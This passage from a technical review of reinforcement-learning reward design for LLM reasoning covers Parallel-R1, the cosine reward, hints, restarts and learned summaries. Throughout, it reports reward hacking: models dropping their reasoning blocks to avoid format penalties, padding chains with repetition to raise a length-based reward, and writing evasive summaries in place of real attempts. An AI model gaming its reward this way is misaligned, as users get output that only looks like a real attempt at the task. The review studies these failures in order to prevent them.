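That difference means a penalty on wrong final answers discourages attempts less than the break-even formula implies. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, so that break-even is 75%. If half of the model's attempts succeed, answering after every attempt loses 1 on average. But suppose the model can sort its attempts afterwards into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of being right and the other with a 10% chance. If it answers only after attempts in the first group, it scores 0.3 on average, while a model that declines without trying scores 0.

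An attempt in the chain is therefore worth making even when the model's chance of being right is below break-even, if the model can judge its own work. If it can't, the attempt adds nothing, and a short refusal is just as good. These experiments mostly test factual knowledge or reading comprehension, so they are weak evidence about how a penalty would affect long derivations.

### Parallel-R1: from exploring to checking

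In *Parallel-R1* (2025), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues observed what they interpret as caution under a reward that gave the model no option to decline to answer. They taught Qwen3-4B-Base to pause in the middle of a solution, write several independent lines of reasoning, summarise them and continue. The model first learned the format from worked examples on easy problems. It then trained on the same problems with a reward that required both a right answer and at least one block of parallel reasoning. Finally, it trained on harder problems with a reward for correctness alone.

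During that last stage, the parallel blocks moved steadily towards the end of the solutions. In an early example, the model used a block to look for a way to solve the problem, while in a later one it first found the answer in a single line of reasoning and then used the block to check it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a risk-averse strategy. They argue that exploring early helps a weak model find a solution, but mainly adds chances to go wrong once the model has improved.

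This resembles collapse into summary at most mildly. The model still took the hard step before it reached the block, and it averaged 48.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO. "Risk-averse" also has a narrow meaning here. The reward has only two levels, so there is no safe middle option, and the policy gains only by being right more often.

The average position of the blocks may also have moved towards the end because training mostly removed the early ones, which could happen even if no block changed its purpose. The share of solutions containing a parallel block fell from 95.6% after the worked examples to 27.3% at the end of training. A late check is useful only if it sometimes changes the answer; otherwise it is closer to a restatement.

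Rewarding exploration directly worked poorly. Zheng and colleagues compared three rewards for a second version of the model, in which the parallel lines of reasoning had no access to each other.

| Reward | Solutions with a parallel block | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 69.7% |
| Parallel blocks | 80.3% | 17.7% | 59.4% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 67.5% |

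The alternating reward used correctness alone for 80% of the updates. In the other 20%, a right answer scored 1.2 with a parallel block and 1.0 without one, and a wrong answer scored −1 either way, so exploration earned a bonus only when the answer was right.

Zheng and colleagues also trained with this reward for 200 updates and then rewarded only correctness. The blocks became rarer, but accuracy on AIME 2025 kept improving and peaked at 25.6%, higher than with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that a period of forced exploration can help even if the model later abandons the format. Because 25.6% is a peak score on a 30-question test, it probably overstates the lasting benefit.

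### Models that stopped using the thinking block

*Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic change. Most training of this kind requires the model to put its reasoning in a thinking block and its result in an answer block. The researchers relaxed this rule to also accept an answer block alone. They trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and logic, and by the end of every run, the model wrote only an answer block.

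The models were less accurate under the relaxed rule than under the strict one in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 3.6 points. On GSM8K, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% with the strict rule and 86.4% with the relaxed one. The reward for correctness should have favoured thinking, so why did the thinking blocks disappear?

Sanyal and colleagues argue that training follows whichever part of the reward is easiest to learn. They tested this with three formats of increasing complexity. When the formats were mutually exclusive and earned equal rewards, every run settled on the simplest. When each format contained the simpler one, the models learned the simplest first. Rewarding the hardest format four times as much as the easiest didn't change which one the models learned first, although the two harder formats then improved together.

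The reward values suggest a second explanation. A right answer earned 3, and a wrong or unreadable one lost 5. A valid format earned another 3, and an invalid one lost 4. In total, a right answer in a valid format earned 6, a wrong answer in a valid format lost 2, and an unreadable answer in an invalid format lost 9. At Gemma-3 12B's final accuracies, the average reward would be 5.57 for thinking and 4.91 for answering directly. If only 4.5% of the thinking chains failed to close a block or ran out of space, and direct answers never did, thinking would no longer earn more on average.

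By this account, the models were avoiding formatting errors rather than wrong answers. This resembles the incentive to summarise, because the extra text could go wrong in a way that a short response could not. But the reward gave no credit for declining to answer, and a direct answer is still a guess at the result, so the models were taking a shortcut rather than writing an evasive summary.

The models may still have been reasoning. The relaxed rule let an answer block contain other text before the boxed result, so a model could still work through a problem there. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5% on GSM8K under this rule, which seems high for a model of that size if it wrote no steps. The responses did become much shorter, so the models at least wrote less of their working.

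A KL penalty of 0.3 prevented the change, but with a penalty of 0.1 the model still found the shortcut. Both penalties are much larger than the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. The stronger penalty also left the model with a lower reward, so it may have blocked useful changes along with the shortcut.

### Charging more for short mistakes

If a model stops reasoning early because a short wrong answer carries little penalty, a developer can increase that penalty. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* with the cosine reward, which depends on both correctness and length. Short chains get a higher reward than long ones when the answer is right and a larger penalty when it is wrong. The reward varies with length along a cosine curve, and a chain that reaches the maximum length gets a separate penalty.

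The cosine reward was originally meant to address chains that grew too long. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write long chains from another model's examples. When it was then trained with a reward of 1 for right answers, its chains kept getting longer until they hit the 16,000-token limit and accuracy fell. The cosine reward made both length and accuracy more stable.

The lower the reward for a right answer compared with a wrong one, the longer the model's chains of thought became. Yeo and colleagues call this "trained risk aversion", because the rewards determine how confident the model has to be before ending the chain is worthwhile. A model that can decline to answer can act on this caution by refusing, but this model had no such option, so it kept writing.

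However, a model can write more without reasoning more. Suppose the reward for a right answer falls from 2 after a very short chain to 1 near the limit, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from -2 to -1. Lengthening a chain from a quarter of the limit to three-quarters raises the reward by 0.71 if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 0.71 if the answer is right. If the extra text has no effect on the answer, padding raises the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

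In the experiments, with enough training, the model began to lengthen its chains on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common. When accuracy was low, the reward pushed length up more strongly, and the model repeated itself more. The penalty on short wrong answers therefore rewarded repetition on the questions where the model most needed to attempt a solution.

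Yeo and colleagues added a second penalty for repeated sequences of words. It worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens and faded quickly for the text before them. But when they made the correctness reward fade quickly too, the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and its performance fell. If the reward shrinks by 1% for each token back from the answer, a step 1,000 tokens back receives less than a ten-thousandth of it.

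With the repetition penalty, chains became shorter and scores on other tests improved. The penalty had to be stronger when training accuracy was lower, so no single setting suited every stage. As with the earlier checks for repetition, a chain could still escape the penalty by restating the question in different words.

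## Making hard attempts succeed more often

Developers can change the reward to move the break-even success rate, or they can keep the reward and raise the share of attempts that succeed. In the two-choice example, an attempt that succeeds 80% of the time earns more than a summary even under the log-probability reward, where break-even is 72%. Raising the success rate depends on whether reward training, with or without help, can teach a model to solve problems it currently fails.

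### Solving more problems, or the same ones more often

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model can solve a given problem at all. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $q$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds (its pass@64) is 47%. For a GRPO group of $k$ rollouts, pass@k is the chance that the group contains a right answer to reinforce. Pass@k means little when $k$ is very large because, as *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) points out, even an untrained network would eventually produce the right answer by luck.

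In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH. They then sampled 64 answers to each test problem at several temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. Training made the answers much more reliable but hardly changed the best pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64.

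The gains went mainly to problems that the model already solved some of the time. Among the training problems, those it had solved in 40% of samples improved most, by 45 percentage points. Among the test problems, those it had solved in roughly 60% of samples improved most, by about 35 points. Of the problems the model had not solved before, GRPO made only two training problems and no test problems solvable.

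If an attempt's success rate rose from 40% to 85%, it would still pass the 72% break-even rate. Training with an outcome reward first might therefore protect such problems from collapse under a harsher reward later, although Qin and colleagues did not test that order. It would not protect problems that the model never solves.

They also had a language model check whether each solution included all the essential steps and carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model usually included the right steps, and GRPO mostly improved how well the models carried them out. Adding up step scores had the opposite effect in Cheng and colleagues' runs, leaving the planning but eliminating the solving. But a solution that lists every step and gets the algebra wrong is already an attempt, so the language model's grades don't measure whether GRPO moved the models away from restating.

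Later studies mostly agree that coverage grows little. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Under tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing in time, and most of the rest came from being right more often. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set, after subtracting the reverse cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reward training solves essentially no new problems, but the fall in pass@64 it reports, from 66.7% to 63.3% on 30 problems, is a difference of only one problem.

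*AuXSpec* (2026) is a clear counterexample. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 samples per problem, the reward-trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

### How rare long chains take over

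Reward training can turn a rare behavior into the usual one, even when it adds no new solutions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in the parity task, where the input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. For example, the answer for −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 is +1. A response can be a long chain that multiplies the numbers one at a time and writes down every running product, or a short one that gives only the answer.

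Learning to give the product of 50 such numbers in one step is extremely hard, while learning to multiply by one more number is easy. A model that first learns from a mixture of long and short examples therefore gets the answer right when it writes a long chain, but guesses when it answers briefly and is right half the time. It writes long chains about as often as they appeared in the examples.

Now suppose that training keeps only the right answers and teaches the model to imitate them. All the long chains survive, along with half of the short ones. If long chains had a share $p$ before the round, their new share is

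$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long chain each round. Starting from 1%, the share of long chains rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and then 39%.

The model's most probable response switches from short to long when the share $p$ of long responses passes 1/3, because continuing then becomes more likely than stopping. A short answer matches the first number of the list half of the time, so after writing that number, the model stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$ and continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model made of linear predictors, that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$.

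In one set of experiments, a small transformer trained on lists of 50 numbers was still guessing after more than ten million examples, a quarter of which included long chains. A few rounds of reward training then raised its accuracy to 100%. Reward training worked less well when it began too early. Chains could then grow longer without the model learning the task, presumably because its long chains were not yet reliable.

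In the two-choice model, reliability determines whether training favours long chains. If long chains are right with probability $q$, each round multiplies their odds by $q/0.5$. At $q = 0.4$, the odds shrink by a fifth each round, and short guesses take over. The same incentive favours long chains in the parity result because they are right more than half the time.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K word problems, with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. Reward training quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on every solution. Responses also grew longer, and the printed ones changed from bare answers to worked solutions. This is direct evidence that the model shifted towards attempting the problems, although it started from empty chains rather than summaries.

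### Priming a model to check and backtrack

A chain can also contain several tries. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success and the model can identify a success, six tries give it a 74% chance of solving the problem, just above the 72% break-even rate. A failed try then only makes the chain longer, provided that the model detects the failure.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this habit in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores. After the same reward training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

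The researchers looked for four habits in the chains: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen habits. They then gave each model 1,000 of these solutions as ordinary training examples before the reward training.

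Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. It stayed at 30% to 35% with two control sets, one with empty chains and the other with chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones. Extra length alone therefore didn't help. Empty chains even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful habits.

The priming examples did not have to be correct. Llama did just as well when they showed the right habits but all ended in wrong answers. This makes sense in Countdown, where the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is continuing to search.

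Priming on game solutions might teach something specific to the game, so Gandhi and colleagues also selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen. Llama improved little after pretraining on the same amount of text with few signs of the habits.

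A second language model counted each habit during training. When the examples contained all four habits, reward training increased checking and backtracking and reduced subgoal-setting and working backwards. More backtracking implies more attempts, since a model must try an approach before abandoning it. But the researchers did not count restatements, and unprimed Llama may have made single, unchecked attempts rather than avoiding the problem.

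### Giving part of the solution

Backtracking doesn't help if none of the tries can succeed. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many hard training questions go without a correct rollout for long stretches. Giving the model a partial solution can make such a question solvable.

*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple calculation to explain why it helps to put part of a solution in the prompt. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It needs about 10,000 samples to find a complete solution without help, but only about 100 if the prompt contains the first half.

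They selected 26,000 hard mathematics questions and added the beginning of a solution to each prompt as a hint. The hint was half of the solution for the first 100 updates and a quarter for the next 1,900. The reward remained 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the tests included no hints. The table gives the average accuracy of Nemotron-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on five mathematics benchmarks.

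| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| Hard questions without hints | 60.4% |
| Hints of one half throughout | 60.3% |
| Hints of one half, then one quarter | 63.3% |

Most of the ten-point gain therefore came from further reward training on hard questions. The shrinking hints added about three points, while longer hints alone added none. Training with shrinking hints also reached the accuracy of training without hints in roughly half as many updates.

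One of the printed examples suggests why. The question asks for the possible values of $f(1000)$, given an equation that the function $f$ must satisfy. According to the hint, $f$ leaves odd numbers unchanged and either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. It follows almost immediately that $f(1000)$ can be any positive even number. Because the hint already contains the hard step, a chain that does little more than restate it could earn the full reward.

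Shorter hints leave more of the work to the model. Without a hint, the model failed 3,812 of the questions in all eight tries. Giving it a quarter of the solution reduced that number only to 3,155, while giving it half reduced it to 143. The quarter hints were surprisingly useful later, given how little they changed the difficulty. Li and colleagues tried removing the hints in a third stage, but saw no further gain.

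After training, the model left five AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 unsolved after 32 tries, down from 11 before training. Its responses also grew longer. Li and colleagues did not classify the chains' content, so their evidence covers accuracy and coverage but not how much restating the chains contained.

Easier questions are not a good substitute for hints, because practising on them may do little for a policy that summarises only on hard questions. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found little transfer from easy problems to hard ones. When they mixed easy problems into training, progress on the hard ones started faster but then stalled at a lower level than with hard problems alone. They attribute this to the interference that Schaul and colleagues described, in which training keeps improving what already earns reward. Bonuses for more varied text and rewards based on pass@k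 didn't make more hard problems solvable either.

Qu and colleagues train on a mix of the original hard problems and versions that include the short beginning of a human-written solution as a hint. Their method solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reward training, measured by pass@16. They suggest that the skill transfers to problems without hints because models often backtrack and reconsider the hint, which gives them practice in situations they will also meet without it.

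Developers can also change the form of a hard problem. *Cog-DRIFT* reports that training on reformulated versions made as many as 18.9% of hard problems solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

### Abandoning a bad start

A model that can solve a problem may still fail because of how it begins. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cut wrong solutions off at different points and let the model continue from each point. For most of these solutions, the chance of success had already fallen considerably after the first 20% of the text.

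Their method gives the model the option of restarting. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and the software cuts each one at a random point. From each cut, the model writes eight continuations, which can end in an answer or a request to start again. Unlike priming and hints, this method changes the reward. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a restart earns an estimate of the success rate from scratch:

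$$r_{\text{restart}} = P_c\,\frac{1-P_r^{5}}{1-P_r}$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_r$ are the shares of right answers and restarts among the continuations from the other seven cuts, and the formula allows up to five rounds. If 30% are right and 20% restart, restarting has about a 37% chance of reaching a right answer, so continuing is better only if the current chain has a higher chance.

Restarting could become a safe way to avoid the problem, as declining did in the abstention trap, but the reward for restarting shrinks as more chains do it, whereas a fixed reward for declining does not. The reward for a restart comes from other chains that answer correctly. If 90% of continuations restarted and 5% were right, a restart would earn only 0.20, and if all of them restarted, it would earn nothing.

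The share of responses with restarts rose from 0.5% to more than 30%. The table compares the method's average accuracy on five mathematics and science tests with that of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both used similar numbers of generated tokens in training.

| Model | DAPO | Re² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 47.4% |
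| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.9% | 60.5% |

Some of this lead comes from extra computation, since the model could restart during the tests until it gave an answer. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods by majority vote with the same number of samples, counting restarts as samples. In that comparison, Re² was consistently ahead only above 64 samples, and with few samples it could do worse than the other method.

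The gain was largest on problems that the DAPO model solved about half the time, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 81.7%. This fits the idea that the gain comes from discarding bad starts. Suppose half of a model's starts lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 50% if it finishes every chain, but close to 90% if it recognises and abandons the bad starts and tries again.

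Neither method helped on problems that the starting model never solved, and the Re² model almost always asked to restart on them. Wang and colleagues measured restarts, right answers and wrong answers, but not whether the abandoned text was an attempt to solve the problem. It was an attempt in their printed example, where the model tried a standard inequality, noticed that the approach had failed and solved the problem another way. But a model could also restart after only restating the question, and the restart rate would be the same.

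### Pretraining on the places where training fails

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched reward-trained models' rollouts for phrases that predict a wrong answer. In the small model OLMo2-1B, trained on GSM8K, a set of such phrases appeared in about 7% of rollouts late in training. Those rollouts were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Reward training did not make the phrases rarer, even though another rollout in the same group reached the right answer for 46% of the affected questions.

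The researchers then retrieved passages containing the phrases from OLMo2's pretraining data. They continued pretraining on 35 million tokens of these passages and repeated the reward training from the beginning. As a control, they used the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

The effect depended on what the phrase signalled. The table compares rollouts from reward training without and with the extra pretraining.

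| Phrase | Model | Rollouts containing it | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's recheck" | OLMo2-1B | 591 → 2,166 | 5.6% → 6.3% |
| "there's a mistake" | OLMo2-1B | 745 → 839 | 6.2% → 8.1% |
| "use Coulomb's" | Qwen3-1.7B | 212 → 997 | 0% → 22.6% |
| "the inverse of A" | Qwen3-4B | 56 → 2,219 | 0% → 49.9% |

Phrases naming a specific operation became far more successful, while phrases about rechecking mostly became more common. Wang and Chen suggest that text can show how to invert a matrix, but not what went wrong in a particular solution. The lesson from Countdown therefore applies less widely, since a model there can settle whether its answer is right just by comparing the result with the target. In a word problem, "Let's recheck" can be followed by another restatement.

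The phrase "the inverse of A" appeared 40 times as often after the extra pretraining, so it probably also appeared on easier questions. The rise from 0% to 49.9% for named operations therefore doesn't show that the model can now solve the 56 cases it had failed.

Overall accuracy changed much less. It was higher with the targeted text than with the control in 10 of 11 settings. For OLMo2-1B on GSM8K, with the extra text added before the last stage of pretraining, accuracy over three runs averaged 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control and 37.4% with no extra text. The three runs varied by about one point, so the advantage over adding no text is uncertain. On MATH-500, pass@32 for Qwen3-1.7B was 91.2% before reward training, 90.6% after it, and 92.2% with both reward training and the targeted text. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by eight questions.

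Wang and Chen measured how often rollouts reached the failing phrases and how often they recovered, which is more informative than accuracy alone. But they did not sort chains into attempts and restatements. A chain can name an operation without carrying it out, so only the higher success rate suggests that more chains now carry out the operations they name.

### Supplying the skill or discovering it

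One objection to these methods is that they supply the missing skill themselves, so training on the reward never has to discover it. The objection fits priming well, since Claude's examples demonstrated the habits that Llama lacked. But the examples didn't need to contain right answers, so Llama still had to learn from the reward which combinations of numbers worked.

Hints are a less clear case. The hint is part of the prompt, and the update trains only the text the model writes after it. Qu and colleagues emphasise that the model isn't trained on the hint itself, because training a model to copy the written solutions tended to limit its later gains. The targeted passages for OLMo2 came from its existing pretraining data, so they gave it more practice with material it had already seen rather than new information.

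The methods may also supply less than the objection assumes. Yang found that two released models trained with hints, one of them from *QuestA*, gained at most 1.8 percentage points from problems that their starting models had failed in all eight tries. Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, supplying each problem's physical set-up in five different ways. The experiment did not show that any of the five beat plain reward training on new problems, but it was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

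Where the skill comes from makes no difference to preventing collapse, because the break-even calculation depends only on how often attempts succeed. It does matter for problems that nobody has solved, because they have no known solution to take a hint from. Restarting and amplifying rare successes can work without a known solution, but only if answers can be checked and the model succeeds at least once.

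## Summaries that help, and how to tell them from evasion

A model that can carry out every step of a long attempt may still fail because it forgets or misreads results it wrote thousands of tokens earlier. Restating those results can make success more likely. A helpful summary can look much like an evasive one, and a similarity penalty would lower the reward for both. Better evidence of whether a summary helps is what the model does after it and what the model would have answered without it.

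### A summary phrase after a bad start

In a pilot experiment for *ReSum*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off wrong solutions at different points and had the model write 100 continuations, with and without a phrase such as "in summary" inserted at the cut. The phrase consistently raised accuracy, by up to 30%. They also found that models' uncertainty about the next token was unusually high just before such a phrase and much lower just after it.

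Their training method, ReSum, repeats this comparison. In the best configuration, the model writes four solutions to a question, and the software makes three branches from each. If a solution already contains a summary phrase, the software removes it and lets the model continue from that point. Otherwise, the software inserts one at a random place. The algorithm then compares each solution with those that contain summaries and, separately, with those that don't.

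A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Every solution with summary phrases also earns a bonus of

$$\frac{0.2\,n + 0.05\,m}{n + m}$$

where $n$ counts the phrases that the model wrote itself and $m$ counts the inserted ones. If all the phrases are the model's own, the bonus is 0.2, whether there is one phrase or ten and whether the answer is right or wrong. So the reward partly pays for useful summaries and partly for any summary at all.

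In the two-choice model, a summary with no attempt receives 0.2 from this bonus. But an attempt can include the phrase too, and its average reward is then $0.2 + q$. The bonus therefore gives the policy no incentive to stop attempting the problem.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ReSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.0% | 37.6% | 41.6% |
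| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.8% | 29.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.0% | 25.5% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.6% | 14.9% | 17.3% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solutions grew longer at first but ended up 18.6% shorter than under DGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to hard questions. The model had evidently not learned to pad its solutions with recaps. Asking untrained models to summarise periodically had much less effect, changing their average scores by −0.2 to +2.1 points.

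It is less clear whether summarising caused the gains. The software's list of summary phrases also includes "wait", "alternatively", "let me verify" and "let me try again", which usually introduce a check or a new attempt. In one printed solution, the model tests $x = 7$ in the equation $\sqrt{x+3} + \sqrt{x-2} = 5$ and finds that it fails. It then writes "To summarize, it seems there was an error", solves the equation again and gets the right answer, 6. Although this is called a summary, it is the kind of backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues found useful in Countdown.

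### Continuing from the summary alone

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2026) makes the model depend on its summaries. The model reasons for a few thousand tokens, writes a summary, and then continues with only the question and that summary. It repeats this for up to five rounds in training.

A warm start teaches the model the format, using existing solutions cut into pieces of up to 6,000 tokens, each summarised by another model in at most 1,000. In the reward training that follows, only the final answer counts, and every token in every round gets the same advantage. An early summary therefore becomes more likely if the later rounds reach the right answer.

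Restating the question is useless in this set-up, since the next round has the question anyway. Such a summary amounts to starting again with one round fewer. (If the model then succeeds, the shared advantage still reinforces the empty summary, so the credit is only right on average.)

The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The averages cover three mathematics tests and one science test.

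| Training | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chains, before reward training | 26.7% | 41.7% | 12,100 |
| Ordinary chains, after | 38.8% | 47.3% | 14,450 |
| Rounds with summaries, before reward training | 29.5% | 44.1% | 14,240 |
| Rounds with summaries, after | 50.9% | 54.0% | 20,020 |
| The same, with a higher reward for fewer rounds | 44.0% | 50.6% | 10,660 |

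The model with summaries wrote about 5,600 more tokens than the one with ordinary chains, which could explain part of its lead. But length doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the model in the last row wrote a quarter fewer tokens than the one with ordinary chains and was still 3.3 points more accurate. That model earned $1 - ((n-1)/5)^2$ for a right answer after $n$ rounds, which is 0.84 for three rounds and 0.36 for five. The lead from summaries was smaller with Qwen3-4B-Base, at 58.7% against 57.1%, without the higher reward for fewer rounds.

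Yan and colleagues also replaced the model's summaries with another model's. Before reward training, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reward training, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, and two other tests showed the same reversal. So reward training had improved the summaries, or at least made them better suited to how this model continues from them. The drop is small, though, so the replacements must have preserved most of what the model needed.

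### Compared with a verbatim copy

Summaries also shorten the text that a model has to read, which could help regardless of what they say. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, separated the effect of shorter text from the effect of the summaries' content. They left the solver unchanged and trained a second model to summarise its work. The solver regularly loses its earlier text and continues from the question, the summaries and its last 128 tokens.

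One test put 64 unrelated multiplication problems in a single prompt. As a control, the solver continued from a verbatim copy of its most recent text instead of a summary.

| What the solver continues from | Right answers |
|---|---|
| All its earlier text | 46.9% |
| A copy of its last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
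| A progress report written by a program and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from discarding old text. Copying the last few lines added 27 points, and the trained summaries added another 8. Training mainly taught the summariser to record progress, since 90.0% of trained summaries listed the completed problems, compared with 51.8% of untrained ones. In one run, an untrained summary mentioned only Problem 13. The solver answered that problem, treated it as the whole task and never attempted the other 51.

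The next table shows accuracy on competition mathematics and three kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a library of program-generated tasks. The solver was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with up to 32,000 tokens per problem.

| Task | All earlier text | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.4% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
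| Futoshiki (number grids) | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

On two of the puzzles, a poor summary was worse than no summary. Trained summaries also did better than verbatim copies on mathematics with both solvers that Cao and Xie tested.

The researchers used a program to find puzzle runs in which the solver wrote that it was giving up. The solver often wrote this when it kept all its earlier text, and most of those runs then fell into repetition. Copying recent text could delay the change, while trained summaries made giving up substantially rarer than either alternative. The solver was the same in every condition, so its training can't explain these differences. A model that stops attempting a problem late in a long chain may be handling long text badly, and developers should rule that out before they blame the reward.

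### Judging a summary by the work after it

Before training, the solver writes eight continuations with all its text in view. The summariser then earns a high reward if its summary lets the solver predict those continuations nearly as well as the full text does, so the reward doesn't depend on knowing the right answers.

A plain average over all tokens strongly favoured copying the end of the text, so here too a likelihood reward favoured a kind of restatement. To correct this, the reward gives each token $y_i$ of a continuation the weight

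$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \log p(y_i \mid \text{full text}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{copied ending})\right)$$

Suppose the next calculation needs the figure of 64 rolls, which the solver worked out much earlier. If 64 has a probability of 0.9 with the full text and 0.1 with the copied ending, its weight is 2.2. A word that is equally likely with either has no weight. The summary therefore earns reward only for information that the copied ending lacks.

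On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, training a summariser only to stay within its length limit cut its typical summary to 139 tokens and lowered the solver's accuracy to 48.1%, from 55.3% with the untrained summariser. Training with the full reward instead raised accuracy to 59.3%.

In all three designs, the model does more work after the summary, and that work affects the summary's reward. InftyThink+ bases the reward on the final answer, ReSum on the final answer plus its fixed bonus, and Cao and Xie on faithfulness to what the solver would have written anyway. Faithfulness doesn't measure success, so if the solver were about to give up, the best summary would make it give up too. Cao and Xie avoid most of this risk by training on the first 4,096 tokens of each solution, where the solver still reasons reliably.

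An evasive summary usually comes right before the answer, and that answer is a guess. The summary's reward depends on the guess, so a good guess makes the summary look useful.

### Cutting the chain short and showing it to another model

One way to test a finished chain is to ask whether the model's answer depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the chain after each token and checking how probable the model's own final answer already is. Their measure, causal importance, is

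$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $T$ is the chain's length, $p_k$ is the probability of the answer given the question and the first $k$ tokens of the chain, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the yes-or-no distributions with these two probabilities. It is 0 when they are equal and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69.

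Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.20 for the first nine-tenths of a chain and 0.98 after that. The chain's causal importance is 0.34. If the probability is 0.98 throughout, the score is 0, because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything. But a low score can also mean that the model solved the problem early and spent the rest of the chain checking. If the probability rose from 0.20 to 0.98 after a twentieth of the chain, the score would be only 0.02.

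The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the chain. The software removes the final answer from the chain and gives the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

A full restatement of the question would pass the sufficiency test, because the other model could use it to solve the problem. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter version of the test that also removes any paraphrase of the question from the chain.

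### Chains that the model doesn't use

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, using GRPO with a reward for the answer alone. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Some of the chains were plainly evasive summaries:

- On small Sudoku puzzles, the model repeated the rules, announced that it would deduce the missing numbers, and stopped.
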